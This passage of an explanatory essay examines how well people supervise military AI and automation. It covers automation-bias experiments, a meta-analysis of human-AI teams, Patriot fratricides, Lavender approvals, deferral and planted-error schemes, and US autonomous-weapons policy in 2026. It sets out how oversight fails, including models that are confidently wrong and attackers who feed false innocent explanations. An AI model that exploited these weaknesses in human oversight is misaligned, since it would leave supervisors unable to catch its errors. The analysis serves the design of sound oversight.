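Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and analyzed good and bad advice separately. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study, using rounds in which a careful person could see the right answer. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of rounds, and the civilians in 9 percent. Only about half the rounds had wrong advice, so the rates among those rounds were about 8 and 18 percent. The cadets also paid more attention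 than the civilians to how well tested the adviser was. Training may explain the difference, but the cadets were volunteers, and the two surveys were three years apart.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and conclude that aversion is the more common error. The 45 percent figure is doubtful because, if about half the advice was correct, it would mean the cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations, although they had identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly in practice. The count probably includes many rounds in which a cadet already had the right answer and kept it.

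The advice in both experiments was wrong about half the time, so neither tested how people supervise a machine that is almost always right. The experiments also could not reveal errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. A supervisor who relied on a Patriot battery to detect incoming missiles would have made this kind of error at Dhahran.

### Does adding a person improve the result?

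Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. They expressed differences in standard deviations to compare results across tasks. On average, people and AI together did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

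The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Combining the two improved on people's results by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI's results by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one experiment, an AI recognised fake hotel reviews 73 percent of the time and people 55 percent, but people with the AI's help scored 69 percent. In a bird identification task, the AI again scored 73 percent, but people scored 81 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the machine at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule it. Showing people the AI's explanations or confidence levels made no significant difference on average.

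These experiments count against putting a person in charge of a system that beats people on 99 percent of cases, but they measured only average performance. A supervisor may still be worth having for the rare failures alone. Suppose a supervisor at the port wrongly stops 4 percent of lifts, and each stop loses the program's ordinary gain of 10 dollars, for an average cost of 40 cents a lift. If one lift in 10,000 goes wrong and costs an extra 100,000 dollars, bad lifts cost an average of 10 dollars a lift. A supervisor who caught only one in ten of them would save a dollar a lift, more than twice the cost of her mistaken stops, before counting her wages.

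People may also contribute more when they answer independently than when they review the machine's answer. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than groups of only humans or only AI models, because doctors and models made different errors. Petrov's call to the radar stations provided a similar independent check, since the radar operators were looking for the missiles with separate equipment rather than reviewing the satellite warning.

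### Hawley and the Patriot crews

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot missile system for the US Army for decades, studied the people who supervised it. After Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the head of the army's air defence school asked him why crews had been so inattentive and trusted the system so completely. His fullest answer is in *Patriot Wars*, a 2017 report for the Center for a New American Security.

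Hawley blamed the army more than the crews. It had automated the Patriot and then treated the remaining human job as easy, although watching a quiet screen for hours and then judging a sudden alarm in seconds is very hard. Training consisted largely of drills with set responses, which taught crews how to run the equipment but not how to recognise when the computer was probably wrong. The army also moved people to other posts before they could become experts. Horowitz and Kahn cite Hawley when they describe how established practice favoured the automatic settings.

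This is one specialist's account and cannot show how much was due to training and how much to the machine's design. But it fits Bainbridge's argument closely and suggests that telling crews to be more sceptical would not have been enough.

Commanders can also set rules that leave a supervisor little to do. Keating recounts a report by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that soldiers in the early Gaza war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a program that identified suspected Hamas members and was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that soldiers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They think Lavender's use reflected how much uncertainty commanders had agreed to accept. If so, a perfectly attentive soldier who followed the rules would still have approved many of the errors.

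### Limits, handovers and test errors

An organisation can avoid relying on a supervisor's attention by restricting where and when a system acts. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) advise commanders to use AI only for tasks and in conditions for which it has been tested. They are particularly wary of forecasts of human behaviour, which can't be checked in advance the way forecasts of where a ballistic missile will land can.

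Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, would allow autonomous weapons at high altitude or over open ocean but not in close combat on the ground. He led an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, intercepted radio messages, his snipers and his machine gunners all indicated that the enemy was approaching. He gave permission to fire, his men hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions, but that a person should still decide. His own case shows that an experienced person can decide badly when all the evidence agrees. His confidence in using autonomous weapons in simple environments also needs some caution, since the Patriot errors of 2003 happened in the open sky.

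Another remedy is for the machine to refer cases to a person when its confidence is low. Suppose a program makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases, and 80 of them are in the 500 cases with the lowest confidence. If a person checks only those 500, about one in six contains an error. If she misses 16 percent of the errors, as Wolfe's volunteers did when one picture in ten had a tool, she misses about 13. The 20 errors in the cases she never sees bring the total to 33. If she checked all 10,000 cases and missed 30 percent of the errors, the total would be 30. In this example, referring only the low-confidence cases is nearly as safe, and she checks a twentieth as many.

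Handing cases to a person when the machine is unsure fails if the machine is confidently wrong, as KataGo was about its ring of stones, and an opponent will look for exactly those errors. The person also has to be ready to take over. The autopilot of Air France Flight 447 handed control to the pilots when its speed readings failed, and they stalled the aircraft. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars sent requests for help faster than its staff could answer them.

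Managers can keep errors from becoming too rare by planting some. Airports do this with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags and then tells the screener that the weapon was planted. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people keep finding rare ones afterwards. Planted errors also let managers estimate how many errors a supervisor catches. If she catches 80 of 100, her true rate for errors of that kind is probably between 71 and 87 percent, but she may do much worse on a failure that nobody thought to plant. Planting errors in a live weapon or warning system is also risky, as the American false alarm of 1979 showed.

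Scharre suggests using AI to look for reasons an alarm might be false. Officers would train a system to look for innocent explanations, such as a training tape, a scientific rocket or a faulty sensor, and then check them. In 1983 such a system might have listed sunlight on clouds as a possible cause. Scharre opposes asking a program for the probability of a nuclear attack, because nobody could test its answers, just as the KGB could not test VRYAN's.

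A system trained to produce arguments that an alarm is false could be tested on many past false alarms. But it would also produce them during a real attack, so a persuasive argument is not evidence by itself. Only the results of the checks should change the odds in the formula. If the radar stations detect nothing, the odds of an attack should fall a great deal, regardless of who suggested calling them. An attacker who knew about the system could also try to give it innocent explanations, for instance by announcing a scientific launch. Officers would therefore need a fixed time limit for the checks, and sources that an attacker could not easily control.

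### When there is no time to review

Some military officials reply that an enemy may not leave enough time for any of this. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how America should respond if its competitors used machines whose "decisions are bad, but they're faster". Warships have had automatic defences since at least the 1980s because crews may have so little time to respond. If an enemy sends ten missiles at 300 metres a second and they appear 27 kilometres away, the crew has 90 seconds. If it needs 15 seconds to review each missile, it can deal with only six of them.

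This is a strong argument for letting a ship defend itself automatically, but it applies to far fewer decisions than people sometimes suggest. Scharre expects even a large exchange of missiles to take hours. A school building does not move, so staff can check it before the war begins. The pressure to hurry may come from the organisation. Kahn and colleagues report that an American army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match the targeting performance of a 2003 unit with more than 2,000 staff, but 20 people cannot check as much as 2,000.

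Nuclear warning is the hardest case because leaders may have only minutes to decide and a mistake could start a nuclear war. Scharre thinks AI could help by detecting launches sooner and more reliably, which would give people more time. He would still leave the decision to people, partly because they understand what is at stake. Soldiers can also follow a vague order, such as to defend themselves without starting a war, and he doubts a machine would interpret it the same way.

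### American policy in 2026

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires rigorous testing of hardware and software. It does not cover cyber weapons, mines or unarmed vehicles.

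The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. Scharre notes that keeping people in the loop has never been official policy, though American officers often say they should stay there. Breaking Defense (2023) quoted Michael Horowitz, co-author of the aircraft experiments and then a Pentagon official, as saying that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites an American government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term. A commander might satisfy the rule by choosing the area, the time and the type of target before launch. Separate American policy, however, keeps decisions about using nuclear weapons under human control, a principle the United States and China agreed on in 2024.

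On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, while holding commanders personally accountable, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). One aim, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary in a letter that the revision could endanger American and allied forces if it shortened testing or limited human judgement. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

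The Pentagon has meanwhile begun to reorganise its drone forces. It announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*) and has since set deadlines for building it up in an internal memo (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Some senators want to put the existing standard into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft of the 2027 defence bill that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and keep people ultimately responsible for the use of force. The draft would also forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear strike, but it does not define human judgement, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents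 involving autonomous weapons to Congress. Those reports could help show how well supervision works, provided they include the failures operators caught as well as the ones they missed.
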